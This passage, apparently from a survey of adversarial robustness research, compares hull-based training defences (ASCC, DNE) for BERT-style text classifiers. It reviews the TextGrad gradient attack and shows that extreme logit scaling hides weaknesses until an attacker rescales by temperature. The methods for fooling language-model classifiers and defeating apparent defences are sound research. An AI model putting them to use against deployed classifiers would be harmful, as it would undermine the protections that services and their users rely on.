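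Lu and colleagues' replication comes closer to the DNE preprint's results on AG News than on IMDB. For an LSTM on AG News under the PWWS attack, they report 89.0% accuracy and the preprint reports 90.9%. On IMDB, they report 72.4% and the preprint reports 82.3%. Their clean accuracy on IMDB is also lower, at 83.5% compared with 88.2%. If they left out the two-hop neighbors or the averaging, that could explain part of the gap.

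### Three results for BERT on clean film reviews

Three papers report very different clean accuracies for hull-trained BERT on IMDB:

| Experiment | Hull method | Substitutes in training | Undefended | Hull-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ASCC | Counter-fitted | 92.2% | 77.5% | −14.7 |
| Benchmark by Li and colleagues | ASCC | Plain GloVe | 92.1% | 87.8% | −4.3 |
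| Lu and colleagues | Based on DNE | As in DNE | 94.1% | 92.9% | −1.2 |

The undefended models differ by only two points, so most of the 15.4-point spread must come from the defenses and how the researchers trained them. One difference is the choice of method. When both methods were trained on the same model in the benchmark, DNE's clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher than ASCC's.

This cannot explain the 10.3-point gap between the two ASCC results. The substitution lists differ, but changing the list in the benchmark moved ASCC's clean accuracy on AG News by only 0.9 points. Sentiment classification could be more sensitive to the list than topic classification, but plain GloVe mixes in antonyms, which should do more harm to sentiment, not less.

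The strength of the search is a more plausible cause. The original ASCC takes ten steps, while *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used the benchmark's implementation of ASCC with five. If the benchmark also used five, its models trained on milder mixtures, which would help explain both their higher clean accuracy and their weaker robustness. Review length, training time and the rule for choosing the final model may also differ. Whatever the cause, hull training does not inevitably reduce BERT's clean accuracy by 15 points.

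### Searching with weights but scoring real words

TextGrad is a white-box attack that uses gradients. Like a hull search, it gives the candidates for each position weights that sum to one. It also gives each position a value that controls whether to change the word there. A hull search would use the weights to average embeddings, but TextGrad treats them as probabilities and draws real texts from them. It computes a gradient at each sampled text and averages the results:

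$$u\leftarrow\Pi\left(u-\eta\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\nabla_u L_{\text{attack}}(x^{(r)})\right)$$

Here u is the set of weights, x⁽ʳ⁾ is the r-th of R sampled texts, η is the step size, and Π returns the weights to the permitted range. The attack loss falls as the original label's lead over the others shrinks, and an added penalty discourages unnatural wording. The gradient still only estimates what a swap would do, but the classifier evaluates only texts made of real words.

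Sampling substantially raises TextGrad's success rate. Without restarts, TextGrad fooled an undefended BERT on 90.3% of the SST-2 film-review sentences it attacked. When Hou and colleagues also removed the sampling, the rate fell to 78.3%, and on AG News it fell from 68.9% to 54.2%. The version without sampling presumably follows gradients at mixtures of words, as hull training does. If so, gradients at mixtures are less useful for finding harmful substitutions than gradients at real texts. However, this BERT had never trained on mixtures, and hull training might make its gradients there more informative.

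Hou and colleagues attacked six robustly trained BERT models, including ASCC. The table gives success rates on SST-2 and on RTE, where the classifier decides whether one text entails another. GBDA, another gradient attack, adjusts a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position.

| Attack | SST-2, ordinary BERT | SST-2, ASCC | RTE, ordinary BERT | RTE, ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
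| TextFooler | 82.8% | 83.5% | 59.6% | 49.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4% | 83.3% | 64.6% | 55.9% |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 27.7% | 68.2% | 34.7% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 92.0% | 71.9% | 67.5% |

On SST-2, ASCC gave almost no protection against TextGrad. On RTE, TextGrad's success rate against ASCC was 67.5%, the lowest among the six robust models but only 4.4 points below its rate against ordinary BERT.

The GBDA row shows how misleading a test with a single gradient attack can be. ASCC would look very strong on SST-2 if GBDA were the only attack, but three other attacks fooled the same model more than 80% of the time. ASCC may make the classifier insensitive to mixtures, which would flatten the gradients that GBDA follows without making real substitutions safe. Hou and colleagues do not test this explanation.

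### Whether training in embedding space is the problem

Hou and colleagues argue that adversarial training fails against strong text attacks when its inner search takes place in embedding space instead of on the input text. They support this by comparing several ways of training BERT on SST-2. The BAE attack in the table takes its candidates from a model such as BERT, as do BERT-Attack and TextGrad.

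| Training | Clean | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| ASCC | 87.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| On TextFooler's texts | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| On TextGrad's texts | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

Training on real texts worked better than ASCC against every attack. The gain from TextGrad's texts even carried over to TextFooler, which chooses its candidates from counter-fitted vectors.

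But the source of the candidates matters too. The model trained on TextFooler's texts also learned from real words, yet it was only 16.0% accurate under TextGrad, closer to ASCC than to the model trained on TextGrad's own candidates. The matched tests by Lu and colleagues show that training on mixtures can protect BERT well when the attacker uses words from the defender's list. Neither paper reports the test needed to isolate the effect of embedding space, in which TextGrad would attack a hull-trained model using only the substitutes that model was trained on.

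Many of TextGrad's successful attacks may not have exposed real classifier errors. Hou and colleagues took 100 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully and asked four people to label the altered versions. The labels matched the originals for only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.8% of BAE's, while random guessing between the two labels would match 50%. In many cases, the attack had evidently changed the sentiment, so the classifier was right to change its answer. Training on such texts with their old labels could also help explain why clean accuracy fell by 12.7 points.

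The evidence therefore suggests that ASCC protects poorly against strong attacks with unfamiliar candidates, but it does not establish that the search in embedding space is the reason.

### Scores that hide the harmful words

Like majority voting, extreme confidence can make a classifier appear robust by giving an attack too little information. Suppose the correct label's logit, or raw score, is 5 higher than the other label's, and deleting "terrible" reduces the gap to 4. The correct label's probability falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, which shows the attack that "terrible" matters. If the model multiplies all its logits by ten, the gaps become 50 and 40. Both probabilities then round to exactly 100% in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attack has no drop to use in choosing which word to replace. The scaling doesn't change the label of any text, so the same texts still fool the classifier.

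In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, and tested it on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Rescaling raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4% and under PWWS from 20.4% to 59.3%, without changing the model's prediction on any given text. The attacks ranked words differently on the rescaled model, with an average rank correlation of word importance between the two models of only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS.

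Training can cause the same problem by accident. Raina and colleagues traced it to gradient normalization, which makes every update to the model's parameters the same size. Ordinary updates shrink as the loss approaches zero, but normalized updates don't, so they presumably keep pushing the logits apart.

An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the logits by a number T, called the temperature, in

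$$p(c)=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{l_k/T}}$$

where l_c is the logit for label c. The attacker chooses the T that makes the probabilities fit a set of labeled examples best, runs the attack on the rescaled scores, and then submits the resulting texts to the original model. This requires access to the logits.

The experiments include a hull-trained model, ASCC:

| Training | TextFooler | TextFooler, rescaled | PWWS | PWWS, rescaled |
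|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| ASCC | 15.1% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| ASCC with gradient normalization | 54.3% | 15.1% | 64.0% | 23.5% |

Ordinary ASCC did not have this problem, since rescaling changed its results by less than 0.1 points. Gradient normalization more than doubled its apparent robustness, but the gain disappeared after rescaling. The last row needs some caution because its rescaled results match those of ordinary ASCC to the last printed digit, including the standard deviations, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. But PGD-K with normalization shows the same pattern with distinct figures, falling from 58.0% to 17.7% under TextFooler after rescaling.

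Without normalization, ASCC's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes was real but hardly better than that of an undefended model. On AG News, ASCC raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 49.8%. The poor result on Rotten Tomatoes may partly reflect the settings. Raina and colleagues list five search steps at a learning rate of 0.03, while the original ASCC used ten steps at a rate of 10. If their search used Adam, as the original did, all five steps together could change the ratio between two words' weights by a factor of only about 1.35, while the original's first step alone could change it by a factor of 485 million. The classifier would then have trained on mixtures close to where the search began.

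Raising the temperature during training, by contrast, improved robustness even after rescaling. A higher temperature forces the model to separate its logits more widely to reach the same loss. With a temperature of 200 and no hull, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%. Adding ASCC raised this only to 27.4%, and lowered accuracy under PWWS from 31.5% to 30.9%.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same weakness in image classifiers for marked ballots. These classifiers often gave one label a probability of exactly 1, and rounding then reduced the gradients to zero. A modified loss restored usable gradients for the attack. The study concerns images, so it is not evidence about hull training.

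Raina and colleagues did not test DNE. Dividing the logits by a constant would be a less complete check for DNE, because its scores also vary with each random draw and rescaling does not remove that noise.
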